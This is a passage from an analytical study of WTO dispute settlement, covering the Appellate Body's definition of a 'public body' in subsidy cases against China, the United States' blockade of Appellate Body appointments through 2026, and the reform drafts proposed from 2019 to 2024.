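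USTR's other objection is harder to answer. A state company with money can hand out the government's resources even if it has no regulatory power, and a regulator without money cannot subsidise anyone, so it is unclear why regulatory power should matter in an agreement about subsidies. The Appellate Body partly avoided this problem by referring more generally to governmental functions. It did not list them, and suggested that they depend partly on what each country's legal order treats as governmental.

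The Appellate Body also relied on the rule about private bodies. It reasoned that a public body can "entrust" or "direct" a private one only if the public body itself has responsibility or authority. This inference is weak because the rule implies that some public bodies can give orders to private companies, but does not require all of them to have that power.

The panel had worried that governments would evade the agreement by acting through companies they owned. The Appellate Body replied that the rule on entrustment and direction already deals with evasion, and that an interpreter should not assume bad faith. It also feared that if any connection to the government made a company a public body, authorities could impose duties without proving that the government was behind the sale. It regarded the agreement as a balance between members that wanted stricter limits on subsidies and members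 that wanted stricter limits on countervailing duties, and concluded that its purpose favoured neither definition.

### The law of state responsibility

The Appellate Body found further support in the general rules on when a state is responsible for the conduct of others. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, adopted articles on this subject in 2001. Under Article 5, a state is responsible for the conduct of an entity that is not one of its organs if the state's law empowers the entity to exercise governmental authority and the entity is acting in that capacity. According to the Commission's commentary, state ownership is not decisive. China argued that Article 5 described a public body, and that the Vienna Convention required the tribunal to take the article into account.

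Several governments objected. The United States pointed out that the UN General Assembly had only "taken note" of the articles, and questioned whether all their details had become customary law. Japan observed that Article 5 does not use the term "public body". Turkey, like the panel, thought the Subsidies Agreement had its own rules on attribution, which displaced the general ones. The WTO Appellate Body answered Turkey that it was applying the Subsidies Agreement and consulting the articles only to help it understand the agreement's terms.

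The Appellate Body did not fully answer the American objection. It said it did not need to decide how far Article 5 reflected customary law, because its conclusion did not depend on that article. But the Vienna Convention directs interpreters to rules that apply between the parties, and on the Appellate Body's own account the articles apply only so far as they reflect custom or general principles of law. The Appellate Body therefore counted Article 5 in favour of its definition without showing that the article met this condition. If this was a mistake, it had little effect, because the main argument rested on the wording of the Subsidies Agreement.

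The Appellate Body acknowledged another difficulty with the comparison. The Commission's articles make a state responsible for particular acts, but under the Subsidies Agreement, once an entity counts as a public body, all its loans and sales of the listed kinds count as the government's. China later tried to use this difference to narrow the definition of a public body.

### A divided result and a divided membership

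Some state-owned companies still counted as public bodies under the new definition. The United States lost on the steel, rubber and petrochemical suppliers because the Commerce Department had relied mainly on ownership. It won on the state-owned commercial banks that had lent to a tyre maker, because the department had cited a Chinese law requiring banks to lend "under the guidance of State industrial policies" and evidence that the government appointed the banks' chief executives. The Appellate Body accepted the department's finding that these banks were public bodies, "whether or not we would have reached the same conclusion".

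On 11 March 2011, the day of the ruling, USTR (2011) issued a statement that began "I am deeply troubled by this report". The United States had more support than it had on zeroing. USTR lists Mexico, Turkey, the European Union, Canada, Australia, Japan and Argentina as also raising concerns when the DSB adopted the report. The United States had not invented the control test for China, since earlier panels had used it for Korean state banks and for Crédit Lyonnais, a French bank that had invested in the aircraft maker Aérospatiale. Michael Cartland, Gérard Depayre and Jan Woznowski, who had taken part in the subsidies negotiations, called the Appellate Body's analysis "internally contradictory" in a 2012 article.

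Other governments had argued for a definition like the Appellate Body's. Norway said that a body's functions, not its owner, make it public. It cited the finance annex to the WTO's services agreement, which uses governmental functions to define a "public entity". India noted that an earlier panel had required evidence that a government actually used its power over a bank it wholly owned. Saudi Arabia argued that ownership alone does not give a company authority to direct anyone else.

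These governments had reason to worry that, under the control test, everything a state-owned company sells could count as a contribution by the state, even if its managers set prices as any private company would. The concern is weakened by the fact that a sale at the market price confers no benefit and so is not a subsidy. But authorities would still have one less thing to prove, and whether a price is a market price is often in dispute.

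### The same companies fail the test again

China brought a second case, DS437, in 2012 over a larger group of American investigations. The panel found that in 12 of them the Commerce Department had again relied only on ownership or control. The United States did not appeal that finding. To comply, the department reopened the 12 investigations and sent the Chinese government a questionnaire about the suppliers and China's industrial policies. China responded in five of the investigations but not in the other seven.

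According to the WTO Appellate Body's 2019 report on the case, the department also relied on a long memorandum about the Chinese state. The memorandum cited China's constitution for a governmental function to "maintain and uphold the socialist market economy", and gave evidence that the government used companies for this purpose, including its control over appointments, its industrial plans and the presence of Communist Party committees inside firms. The department concluded that every Chinese company in which the state held full or controlling ownership was a public body, and that companies with smaller state shareholdings, or none, could also be public bodies if other evidence showed meaningful state control.

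The department applied this reasoning and found that all the suppliers at issue were public bodies. In practice, majority state ownership was again enough to make a company in China a public body, though the department now justified this with evidence about the country's whole economic system.

China objected that selling steel to a pipe maker was not the same as upholding the socialist market economy. It wanted authorities to show a "clear logical connection" between the governmental function and the particular sale. It also pointed out that the United States, in an earlier dispute with India, had tied the relevant functions to the kinds of contribution listed in Article 1.1. The United States replied that the company had to be governmental, not each of its transactions, because otherwise a state body could avoid the agreement by acting outside its normal role.

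The compliance panel rejected China's argument, and in July 2019 so did all three Appellate Body members who heard the appeal. The United States won on public bodies under the definition it had opposed for eight years.

One of the three nevertheless wrote a separate opinion attacking that definition. The member argued that governmental authority was one way to identify a public body, but that the Appellate Body had made an "original mistake" in 2011 by treating it as necessary. Later rulings added new considerations but kept the phrase the member considered flawed, and in 2019 both sides claimed to satisfy it while disagreeing sharply about what it meant. The member blamed "undue emphasis on 'precedent'", a habit the Appellate Body had defended in the zeroing cases by demanding "cogent reasons".

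The member proposed that an entity could be a public body if the government has "the ability to control" it or its conduct in order to convey financial value, even if the government has not used that ability. This would answer one of USTR's complaints. In a dispute over Turkish pipes, a panel had considered the government's power to intervene in a company insufficient without proof that it had intervened. But the 2019 majority kept the old wording and saw no need for a clearer statement.

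### What authorities must prove, and what happened to the duties

Under the majority's approach, investigators must look for evidence about each entity and explain why it has governmental authority. A statute may grant that authority expressly. If none does, investigators can rely on a sustained practice of performing governmental functions, or on many signs of government control together with evidence that the government has used that control. A majority shareholding is relevant but not enough on its own. Investigators do not need to connect the governmental function to each loan or sale.

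It must then prove the benefit, which the United States found harder. The Commerce Department had compared Chinese input prices with prices outside China, arguing that the state had distorted the Chinese market. In an earlier appeal in the same dispute, as Third World Network reports, the Appellate Body held that the choice of comparison depends on whether market forces set the local prices, not on whether the supplier is a public body. In 2019 the majority upheld a finding that the department had not adequately explained how government intervention distorted prices in four investigations, including the one on solar panels. The member who wrote the separate opinion dissented here too, and thought the department's hundreds of pages of analysis and evidence deserved a proper review.

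USTR's *Statement on WTO Appellate Report on China Countervailing Duties* (2019) welcomed the report as recognition that China uses state-owned enterprises to subsidise its economy, but criticised the majority's ruling on prices. Hart and Murrill note an oddity in the American position. The agreement refers to market conditions "in the country of provision" and does not mention foreign prices, yet the United States had argued for using them and the Appellate Body had agreed. The United States therefore benefited from gap-filling in that instance.

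There is little sign that the public body rulings reduced American duties on Chinese goods. When the department reopened the 12 investigations, it reached the same conclusion about every supplier, so its new findings on public bodies gave it no reason to lower the rates. In January 2022 an arbitrator allowed China to retaliate against $645.121 million of trade a year, according to WITA, an American trade association. China had asked for $2.4 billion, and the United States had proposed $120 million. The award means some unlawful duties were still causing substantial harm, but the violations behind it did not concern public bodies, an issue the United States had won in 2019. This evidence is indirect. A firmer answer would require comparing each product's rates before and after the new determinations, and separating the effect of the public body rulings from that of changes in the price comparisons.

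### A term that came to matter more

The rulings on public bodies left the United States free to impose the same duties if it investigated more thoroughly, whereas the rulings on zeroing prohibited a method of calculation regardless of the evidence. The United States faced extra work and uncertainty about how much evidence would be enough. The Appellate Body also had a stronger case for choosing a single definition than it had in the zeroing disputes, because the special anti-dumping rule that protects any permissible reading did not apply. And since the agreement used the term "public body", the Appellate Body had to give it some meaning.

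The text may not have been enough to settle which meaning was right. Hart and Murrill suggest the wording may be too imprecise to apply consistently to the conduct in dispute, and add that the two governments offered the tribunals only their own competing definitions. Cartland, Depayre and Woznowski's criticism is evidence of how some negotiators understood the term, but it does not establish that the governments had agreed on a meaning.

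When governments signed the Subsidies Agreement in 1994, leaving the term "public body" vague caused few immediate problems. China joined the WTO in 2001. Its state companies supplied basic materials to its exporters, and the Commerce Department later found that its banking sector was almost entirely state-owned. The definition had previously mattered for a few banks in Korea and France, but it now affected duties on a wide range of goods from one of the largest trading nations.

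By then members also found it harder to agree on a definition. In January 2020 the trade ministers of the United States, the European Union and Japan declared that a public body need not possess, exercise or be vested with governmental authority. USTR cites their statement to support its position, but the statement did not bind other WTO members. The three would in practice have needed China's agreement to turn it into an authoritative interpretation, and Chinese companies benefited from the existing definition.

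## How the United States stopped appointments, and its stated reasons

The United States emptied the Appellate Body over nine years, starting in 2011, when the Obama administration declined to support a second term for Jennifer Hillman, the American member. Second terms had been close to routine until then, and the administration gave no public reason. Another American, Thomas Graham, took her seat, so the Appellate Body kept its seven members.

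Two years later the United States opposed James Gathii, a Kenyan law professor working in Chicago, as the successor to a departing South African member. The seat stayed empty until the DSB appointed Shree Baboo Chekitan Servansing of Mauritius in the autumn of 2014.

In May 2016 the Obama administration blocked a second term for Seung Wha Chang of Korea, and this time it explained why. American officials objected to the reasoning in several appeals that Chang had helped decide. In one, a dispute between Panama and Argentina over financial services, they complained that more than two thirds of the analysis had no bearing on the result. Three members decide each appeal and sign a single report, so the United States was holding Chang responsible for reasoning he shared with two colleagues. This refusal prompted the letter from all the living former members to the DSB's chair. The United States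 still accepted the tribunal itself, and in November 2016 it joined the consensus to fill the two empty seats with Hyun Chong Kim, also of Korea, and Hong Zhao of China.

From 2017, the Trump administration refused to let any selection process begin, regardless of the candidates, so the Appellate Body shrank as its members' terms ended.

| Date | Who left | Members remaining |
|---|---|---|
| June 2017 | Ricardo Ramírez-Hernández (Mexico) | 6 |
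| August 2017 | Hyun Chong Kim (Korea), who resigned to become trade minister | 5 |
| December 2017 | Peter Van den Bossche (Belgium) | 4 |
| September 2018 | Shree Baboo Chekitan Servansing (Mauritius), denied a second term | 3 |
| December 2019 | Ujal Singh Bhatia (India) and Thomas Graham (United States) | 1 |
| November 2020 | Hong Zhao (China) | 0 |

American officials set out most of their case after the refusals had started. USTR's *U.S. Statement Under Item 5 at the June 22, 2018, DSB Meeting* (2018) covers appeals that exceeded the time limit. USTR's *U.S. Statement at the Meeting of the WTO Dispute Settlement Body* (2018), from that October, covers rulings the United States considered unnecessary. Other governments kept asking for a selection process. One proposal, described in the trade-press story *U.S. continues block of Appellate Body appointments*, called for governments to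 nominate candidates within 30 days and a committee to recommend names within 60. The United States answered that nobody had dealt with its concerns. After 10 December 2019 the Appellate Body no longer had the three members it needed to hear an appeal, and USTR published its full report two months later.

President Biden's administration and President Trump's second administration both continued to block appointments. *US blocks Appellate Body appointments, highlighting its sovereignty* (Kanth, 2025) reports that when the United States refused for the 90th time, in September 2025, it said it would advance its interests while preserving its sovereignty. On 24 November 2026, Colombia presented the proposal for the 102nd time, on behalf of 132 members. The WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026) records that more than 25 of them spoke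 in support. Colombia argued that talks on reform were no reason to leave the seats empty, since the DSU requires members to fill them. The United States replied that it could not accept a fully working Appellate Body while those talks continued.

At the same meeting the United States recalled that in October it had identified 56 examples, from 2000 to 2019, of the Appellate Body creating new rights and obligations. That is nearly three a year, and far more than the six lines of interpretation that USTR had analysed at length in 2020. Other members have not accepted this American count of alleged errors. The Appellate Body had decided 101 appeals by 2011, many of them with several disputed readings, so the 56 examples could reflect either habitual overreach or the ordinary share of close questions that one large litigant thinks a court got wrong.

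### Late reports

Hart and Murrill list seven procedural complaints in the American case. One is that the Appellate Body, during the zeroing disputes, required panels to have "cogent reasons" for departing from its earlier rulings, which treated those rulings as precedent. The complaint about deadlines is based on the clearest rule, the 90-day limit in Article 17.5.

By USTR's count, the Appellate Body finished 87 of its first 101 appeals within 90 days. In the other 14 it got the parties' consent to take longer, and in at least ten appeals the parties signed letters agreeing to treat the late report as on time. That practice ended in 2011, when the Appellate Body took 104 days to decide a dispute over American duties on Chinese tyres and did not get both sides to agree to the delay. The United States had won the case, but it protested when the DSB adopted the report, and Japan, Australia,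 Chile, Argentina, Costa Rica and Guatemala raised similar concerns.

Appeals after that averaged about 133 days, up from about 90, and from May 2014 the Appellate Body finished none on time. USTR's averages exclude the very large disputes over aircraft subsidies. Its data cover only reports circulated by 1 October 2017, so the blockade can explain little of the increase.

The Appellate Body said in its defence that it could not finish appeals in 90 days because Article 17.12 required it to address every issue the parties raised. USTR replies that a tribunal can address an issue by explaining why it need not decide it, as the Appellate Body did in 2005 in a case about American cotton subsidies. But USTR's own figures give the defence some support. In disputes that the United States brought, panels took an average of 330 days between 1995 and 2000 and 522 days between 2015 and 2020, a larger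 proportional increase than in appeals. USTR blames the Appellate Body for "some portion" of this increase, because one of its rulings on how complainants must word their requests gave respondents a new way to challenge a panel's jurisdiction. The rest of the increase suggests that disputes had become bigger.

A heavier workload does not explain why the Appellate Body stopped asking the parties for their consent. Asking would have taken little effort, and the old letters had kept the rule intact while allowing exceptions. Delay also does harm in the WTO, because a losing government has to change its measure in future but owes nothing for the past, so each extra month of an appeal lets it charge an unlawful duty for another month.

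USTR argues that when an appeal report is late, the losing government "can credibly assert" that it need not comply. If so, hardly any appeal decided after May 2014 would bind the loser, even where the United States had won.

### Members who stayed on after their terms

In 1996 the Appellate Body adopted Rule 15, which allowed a member whose term had ended to finish any appeal already assigned to that member if the Appellate Body agreed and notified the DSB. Without such a rule, a colleague who had not attended the hearing would have to take over, or the three judges would have to start again.

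USTR objects that by letting former members keep hearing appeals under Rule 15, the Appellate Body was in effect making appointments, a power that belongs to the DSB. Some former members heard appeals for more than a year after their terms ended, and one had joined a case three days before leaving office. Chang and Servansing both completed appeals under the rule after the United States had denied them second terms, so a government could refuse to reappoint someone and still receive rulings from that person.

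USTR also questions how members were paid. Members received about 9,415 Swiss francs a month plus a fee for each day worked, which could total about 300,000 francs a year, and former members kept receiving both while their cases lasted. This gave them a financial reason to work slowly, though USTR does not show that anyone did.

Defenders of the practice pointed to Article 17.9, which lets the Appellate Body draw up its own working procedures. Article 17.1 requires members to serve on cases in rotation, and China argued that Rule 15 protected this rotation. In a November 2017 note to WTO members, the Appellate Body said that other international tribunals have similar rules and that, until recently, no party to an appeal had questioned Rule 15.

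USTR has good legal arguments against Rule 15. The International Court of Justice lets departing judges finish their cases, but under a Statute that states agreed to. The Appellate Body itself had held in 1998 that a panel could not use its working procedures to modify the DSU. India had objected to Rule 15 as early as February 1996, although it called the practical need "understandable". The problem was small, though. India wanted the DSB to approve each extension instead of merely receiving notice, and the members could have arranged that with one decision.

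The history supports the US position less well. USTR maintains that it has long considered the practice improper, but the only early protest it quotes is India's. The United States made Rule 15 a prominent grievance in 2017, when it was already refusing to fill seats.

### Facts and national law

In a 1998 ruling on hormone-treated beef, the Appellate Body accepted that Article 17.6 in principle barred it from reviewing a panel's findings of fact. But Article 11 provides that a panel "should make an objective assessment" of the facts, and the Appellate Body held that whether a panel had done so was a legal question. A losing party could then challenge a panel's view of the evidence by arguing that the panel had not assessed it objectively.

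USTR argues that "should" expresses a hope, not a duty, so an appeal tribunal has nothing to enforce. It also objects that the Appellate Body relaxed its standard for intervening. At first a party had to show an error so egregious that it cast doubt on the panel's good faith, but over time less serious errors were enough. The defence is that some check is necessary. If a panel ignored half the evidence, a tribunal that could correct only the panel's reading of the treaty would have to uphold a worthless result.

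The argument over national law is more evenly balanced. A statute might say that officials "may" raise a duty, and the two governments might disagree about whether the country's own courts treat that word as an order. USTR regards the answer as a fact for the panel to find from evidence, as international courts traditionally have. The Appellate Body treated such questions as legal ones and decided them afresh, because whether a statute breaks a WTO rule depends on what the statute requires. But the parties could not submit new evidence on appeal, so three of its members might settle the meaning of an American law with less material than the panel had.

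### Rulings that the dispute did not need

American officials use the term "advisory opinion" for a finding that was not necessary to resolve a dispute, and define it as "a non-binding statement on a point of law". No article of the DSU prohibits such statements by name. The United States infers a prohibition from Article 3.7, which makes "a positive solution to a dispute" the aim of the system, and from the members' exclusive authority to adopt interpretations.

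In a 2017 appeal about Indonesia's import licences, for example, the Appellate Body ruled on an Indonesian argument about a GATT exception for farm products while acknowledging that its answer could not affect the outcome. Because panels were under pressure to follow the Appellate Body's reasoning, an aside in a case between two countries could become the rule for a third country that had never had the chance to argue the point.

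The Appellate Body again relied on its duty to address each issue. In a farewell speech in May 2018, which USTR quotes, Ramírez-Hernández urged the members to resolve the tension between that duty and the aim of settling disputes. He had identified a real defect in the DSU. Its drafters wanted an appeal tribunal that would address everything, finish in 90 days and add nothing unnecessary. They expected governments to use it rarely, but governments appealed more than 60 per cent of panel reports. The Appellate Body still had choices within these limits, and it tended to resolve the conflict by writing more and taking longer.

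USTR also accuses the Appellate Body of doing too little. Under Article 19.1, a tribunal that finds a violation "shall recommend" that the government correct it. In a case about Chinese raw materials, the Appellate Body suggested that no recommendation was necessary if the government had repealed the measure during the panel proceedings. USTR fears that a government could escape a recommendation by repealing a measure and later reinstating it. The last complaint on USTR's list concerns the Appellate Body's remarks on how the DSB should do its own work, such as adopting reports and appointing members.

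### What the American losses show

USTR reports that by 2020 members had filed 155 disputes against the United States, more than a quarter of all WTO disputes, and that no other member had faced a hundred. It says "up to approximately 90 percent" of the disputes pursued against the United States led to a finding of violation, and concludes from this that the WTO ruled against an American measure between five and six times a year for 25 years.

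That last figure appears to come from mistakenly applying the 90 per cent to all 155 disputes, which gives about 140, and dividing by 25 to get 5.6. Many disputes end before any panel rules, because the governments settle or the complainant loses interest, so they cannot produce a finding of violation. The 90 per cent makes sense as a share of the cases that reached a decision, which are considerably fewer than 155.

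Even as a share of decided cases, a 90 per cent loss rate is ordinary for a respondent. The 2018 *Economic Report of the President*, written by White House economists, put the American success rate as a complainant at about 86 per cent and the average for all complainants at about 84 per cent. Governments usually drop weak claims rather than pay lawyers for years and annoy a trading partner, so most cases that reach a ruling are strong. The 90 per cent figure also counts a case as lost if the complainant wins only one claim out of ten.

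The high number of complaints against the United States also has ordinary causes. The country is one of the world's largest importers and a heavy user of anti-dumping and countervailing duties, which foreign exporters have every reason to challenge. It has also brought more complaints than any other member. Particular rulings may still have been wrong, but the loss rate is not evidence of bias, because a tribunal that applied the agreements faithfully could have produced the same figures.

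### Four explanations of the American motive

The United States sometimes complained about overreach when it had nothing to gain, as it should have if it was acting on principle. It protested that the tyres report was late even though it had won the case, and it opposed Chang partly over a dispute between Panama and Argentina. It was less consistent on the substance of trade law, as shown by its argument for using foreign prices to measure Chinese subsidies.

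USTR also claims that the Appellate Body ruined the WTO as a place to negotiate, because governments tried to win through litigation what they could not get through negotiation. As proof, it says that members have agreed on no substantive new rules since the WTO began. That is wrong, because the Trade Facilitation Agreement, on customs procedures, came into force in 2017. The members' long failure to agree on farm trade had other causes, though a government might well hesitate to sign new rules if it distrusts the people who will interpret them.

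Losses over trade remedies explain more of what the United States complained about. Trade remedies are anti-dumping duties, countervailing duties and safeguards (temporary protection against a surge of imports). Of the six lines of interpretation that USTR criticises at length, five concern trade remedies and the other concerns discrimination in technical regulations. The Third World Network account of the American position in 2018 gives much the same list. Congress had already objected in the Trade Act of 2002 to a pattern of rulings that restricted trade remedies. Robert Lighthizer, who ran USTR during President Trump's first term, had spent decades as a lawyer for American steel producers, the main users of these remedies. But this explanation doesn't account for the timing, because the United States had lost most of the zeroing cases by the end of 2009 and was still agreeing to appointments.

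China's rise helps to account for the delay. The 2011 report in which the Appellate Body defined a public body also limited how governments could combine anti-dumping and countervailing duties. An anti-dumping duty calculated with special methods for non-market economies may already offset a subsidy, so adding a countervailing duty can count that subsidy twice. The Appellate Body required authorities to avoid this, and USTR regards that requirement as an invention. Together with the rulings on price comparisons, the requirement affected the main American defences against Chinese state support just as Chinese exports were becoming the leading concern in Washington's trade politics. USTR's central charge in 2020 was that the Appellate Body's errors favoured non-market economies. But China cannot have started the quarrel, because India, the Europeans, Japan and Mexico brought the important zeroing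 cases, and Congress complained only months after China joined the WTO.

The remaining possibility is that the United States objects to being bound by any international tribunal, a prospect that has long made it uneasy. When Congress approved the WTO agreements in 1994, it provided that American law would prevail over them in any conflict, and the administration assured it that only Congress could change federal law in response to a ruling. In USTR's *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (2026), officials defended the limits on the Appellate Body as protection against rules "that the U.S. Congress has not approved". In *US Further Perspectives on WTO Reform* (2026), the United States cites a speech that Jamieson Greer, the current head of USTR, gave that February, titled "Don't Let International Law Get in the Way of Peace and Prosperity".

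However, the United States helped design the system of automatic adoption because other governments had been blocking rulings in its favour under GATT. It kept bringing and defending cases before panels while it blocked appointments to the Appellate Body. When Turkey and the European Union used ad hoc arbitration instead of an appeal in 2022, the United States told the DSB that it did not object to members using such procedures, according to *Comments by WTO Members on the First Article 25 Arbitration Appeal* (2022). In that arbitration, two governments agreed in advance to accept a decision about their own dispute, and the decision bound nobody else. The American position in those years is therefore better described as hostility to a permanent tribunal whose interpretations extend to every member.

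These explanations fit different periods. The United States' underlying grievance was about trade remedies, and the procedural breaches let it make a respectable legal case that other governments partly accepted. China made the dispute matter more. Opposition to binding rulings in general looks more plausible as an explanation for 2025 and 2026 than for 2011 or 2016, when American officials were still trying to change who sat on the tribunal.

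Party politics explains little of the US blockade. A Democratic administration blocked Chang's reappointment, a Republican one stopped all appointments, and the next Democratic one did not lift the blockade. Members of Congress from both parties had complained about the Appellate Body for years. Other governments that expected a US election to end the dispute were wrong to attribute it to one party.

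### Why refusing was the cheapest option

The United States could have pursued its complaints in several other ways, but all were harder or riskier than blocking appointments. Leaving the WTO takes only six months' notice, but other members would then have been free to raise tariffs on American goods or treat them worse than other countries' goods. Overriding the zeroing or public body rulings would, in practice, have required the consent of the governments that had gained from them.

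The United States could also lose cases and ignore the rulings, and to some extent it already did. In April 2026 USTR filed its latest status report on a ruling about Japanese hot-rolled steel that the DSB adopted in 2001. The administration was still planning to "confer with the U.S. Congress" about the parts it had not carried out. It reported the same about a 2000 ruling on a copyright exemption for music played in bars and shops. These cases weaken the claim that three people in Geneva can impose rules on Americans, since the rulings did not change American law. But a government that ignores a ruling risks authorised retaliation, and China had obtained permission for $645 million a year in retaliation.

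Blocking appointments removed even that risk. The DSB cannot adopt a panel report or authorise retaliation over it while an appeal is pending, so a losing government can stop a ruling by appealing to a tribunal with no members. Kanth (2026) reports in *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional* that on 24 February 2026 the United States refused appointments for the 95th time and, at the same meeting, appealed against a panel ruling on its clean-energy tax credits. Other governments can block rulings that the United States wins in the same way, which is the blockade's main material disadvantage for Washington. The United States may still consider the blockade worthwhile, because it faces more complaints than any other country and is willing to impose tariffs on its own authority.

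The method was also easy to carry out, because the United States had only to withhold its agreement each time a term expired. Each refusal looked like a postponement that it could reverse the following month. Ending the tribunal outright would have meant amending the DSU, which the other members would have refused to do. The duty to fill vacancies falls on the DSB as a whole, and the DSU has no penalty for a member that blocks an appointment. By November 2026 more than three quarters of the membership supported the proposal. That was not enough to fill a seat, although on paper it would be enough to adopt an authoritative interpretation of a WTO agreement.

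Unlike seeking an override, blocking appointments does not require a government to propose anything. The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) wrote in 2020 that its purpose was to explain the problem and "not dictate solutions". Six years later, its officials told the WTO's Dispute Settlement Body that members should first reflect on whether a reformed system was possible.

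## Attempts to rewrite the Appellate Body's mandate, 2019 to 2026

By early 2019 the Appellate Body had only three members left. David Walker, New Zealand's ambassador to the WTO, was leading informal talks on a text that might persuade the United States to end its blockade of appointments. On 15 October he gave the General Council a two-page draft decision that addressed most of the American complaints, in *Informal Process on Matters Related to the Functioning of the Appellate Body* (Walker 2019). The United States responded at the same meeting, and *WTO's Appellate Body Reform* (Stewart 2019) reproduces its statement.

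| Subject | Walker's draft | American objection |
|---|---|---|
| Expired terms | Members take no new appeals in their last 60 days, but may finish one if the hearing took place before their term ended | This departs from the DSU and gives former members an open-ended term |
| Deadline | The report is due within 90 days unless the parties agree to an extension | The existing rule was already clear, and the Appellate Body broke it |
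| Facts and national law | The meaning of national law is a fact, so nobody can appeal it; the Appellate Body may not review the facts afresh | The Appellate Body would reply that it already complies, because it had turned questions of fact into questions of law |
| Advisory opinions | The Appellate Body rules only on issues the parties raise, and only as far as the dispute requires | It presumably believes it already does this |
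| Precedent | Rulings create no precedent, but panels and the Appellate Body should take relevant earlier reports into account | This leaves alone the words "security and predictability", on which the Appellate Body had based its demand for "cogent reasons" |
| Overreach | The draft repeats Articles 3.2 and 19.2 and requires adjudicators to follow Article 17.6(ii) in anti-dumping cases | The Appellate Body would reply that it already follows Article 17.6(ii), on a reading that makes the clause useless |

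Much of the draft repeated the DSU, but some provisions would have changed practice. The draft would have barred the Appellate Body from deciding for itself what a national statute means. It would have let the parties extend the time limit that Article 17.5 of the DSU sets for every appeal. The search for a successor would have started automatically 180 days before a member's term ended, which would have removed the step the United States was blocking. But the DSB would still have made the appointment by consensus, so the United States could have objected at the end of the search.

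The draft would probably have changed nothing on zeroing. In *Stainless Steel* the Appellate Body said it had considered Article 17.6(ii) and found that the agreement allowed only one reading. A tribunal that still believed this could have prohibited zeroing again while obeying Walker's text. The passage on precedent could also have supported either result. A panel that wanted to allow zeroing could have cited the sentence that rulings create no precedent, and the Appellate Body could then have reversed the panel by citing the next sentence, which calls consistency and predictability "of significant value".

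Japan's trade ministry, METI, recalls that a great majority of members supported the decision. The South Centre, a research body set up by developing countries, regarded it as a set of concessions to Washington. Its *Lights Go Out at the WTO's Appellate Body* (2019) includes as one concession the confirmation of the anti-dumping clause that the United States had obtained to protect zeroing. This concession was smaller than it appeared, because the two sides had disagreed only about what the clause allowed, not about whether it applied.

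### Why restating the rules did not satisfy Washington

American officials told the General Council that members were avoiding the question of why the Appellate Body had thought it could ignore plain rules. They suggested that governments had tried to win through litigation what they could not win in negotiations, and that some governments, and perhaps some Appellate Body members, saw the tribunal as an international court with wider powers than the DSU gave it. They also said that a few governments had excused late reports. Until members agreed on the cause, the officials argued, new language would only "paper over" the problem.

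The objection is sound where Walker's proposed decision repeated words the Appellate Body had already interpreted, but it is less fair to the governments that supported him. Walker told them that adopting the decision would express a shared assessment that the Appellate Body had, in some respects, not functioned as the DSU intended. That was close to the admission the United States was asking for. The United States also proposed no wording of its own. It asked what the consequences would be if the Appellate Body kept ignoring its limits, and left other members to suggest them.

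Stewart, a Washington trade lawyer, proposed adding penalties to Walker's draft. An appeal that ran past 90 days without the parties' agreement would end with no decision. The DSB would then consider the panel report, but the complainant would lose its right to retaliate. This would have put pressure on the Appellate Body to meet the deadline, but it would also have given a losing government a reason to make its appeal as long and complicated as possible, since missing the deadline would save it from retaliation.

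Stewart's draft also prohibited adjudicators from filling gaps, reading obligations into silence, or construing ambiguous language to require one particular meaning. That would have helped the United States on zeroing more than anything Walker proposed. But the Appellate Body had claimed to find a ban on zeroing in the definition of dumping and the ceiling on duties, so it would have denied that it was filling a gap. The rule on ambiguity would also have been hard to apply to a term such as "public body", which a tribunal must give some meaning before it can decide the case. Finally, Stewart would have let governments ask the Appellate Body to re-examine its old rulings and report whether the new rules would have changed them, which would have left it to judge the complaint that it had overreached.

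### From American objectives to the Molina draft

In June 2022, WTO ministers meeting in Geneva promised to hold talks aimed at having a fully functioning dispute system by 2024. The United States had begun its own informal talks that April, asking governments to describe their interests instead of defending positions. *Reforming WTO Dispute Settlement System*, a paper by Kaushik and Mann for the Indian research institute RIS, reports that these talks produced a list of 232 interests, which negotiators turned into 70 proposals. From February 2023, Marco Molina, Guatemala's deputy ambassador, led the work as a volunteer.

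In July 2023, the United States circulated a paper that listed ten objectives but contained no draft text. *No room for trade disputes on national security issues, says US* (Kanth, 2023) quotes it at length. American officials wanted a system that could not change members' commitments without the consent of all of them, left governments room to protect workers and democratic values, and stayed out of disputes over essential security. They also wanted "consistent" adjudication, but did not explain how separate panels would reach consistent results if none had to follow another. The paper did not mention keeping an appeal. According to Kanth's sources, at a meeting in June, China, the European Union, Canada, India and others had opposed an American proposal on appeals that negotiators regarded as toothless.

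Molina's draft ministerial decision of February 2024 ran to 37 pages. ECIPE's *WTO Dispute Settlement Reform Hinges on Washington* notes that he filled it with references to mediation, good offices and arbitration because American officials thought the WTO had turned into a trade court. The section reserved for appeals was empty, but in other sections Molina went further than Walker had in telling adjudicators how to read the agreements.

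Under the rule on precedent, earlier reports "shall have no precedential effect". An adjudicator could use one only if it was relevant and its analysis persuasive, or to explain why the new case was different. Nobody could presume that a report was persuasive. The four panels that resisted the Appellate Body on zeroing could have relied on this rule, but panels that agreed with the Appellate Body could have kept following it by calling its reasoning persuasive. The blog post *WTO Dispute Settlement Reform Proposals on the Role of Precedent* (2024) therefore says the rule could either change almost nothing or lead panels to reason through each question themselves and reach conflicting results more often.

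The draft also changed what a complainant must prove. According to Mohamadieh (2024), in *Commentary on the Draft Text of the Informal Discussions*, a complainant would have to show "the existence of a commitment in the text" that covers the challenged conduct. Otherwise, the adjudicator would have to reject the claim. In a zeroing case, the United States would have replied that the text never mentions the practice. Mexico or Japan would have pointed to Article 9.3, which caps the duty at the margin of dumping, and argued that zeroing breaks that commitment. The rule would have decided a case only if the adjudicator considered it evenly balanced, and the Appellate Body never described zeroing that way.

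Molina's draft also gave some prominence to negotiating history. This might have helped the United States, because governments had proposed a ban on zeroing but had not adopted one. Mohamadieh objects that the Uruguay Round has no official negotiating history for adjudicators to consult.

One proposal would have given members a larger role in interpretation, through an Advisory Working Group made up of members. After the DSB adopted a report, the group would have discussed legal interpretations and could have recommended an authoritative interpretation under Article IX:2, but it could not have reopened the dispute. Members had lacked a place to discuss rulings they thought wrong, and the group would have provided one, but it would not have made agreement easier. The exporting countries that had won the zeroing cases would have had no reason to join a consensus in favour of zeroing.

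Developing countries also objected. Egypt, India and South Africa complained in November 2023 that the agenda came from the earlier American-led talks, that small delegations could not follow so many overlapping meetings, and that members could not submit their own text. The draft said little about special treatment for poorer members. Many governments considered Molina's draft too close to American wishes, but the United States did not accept it either.

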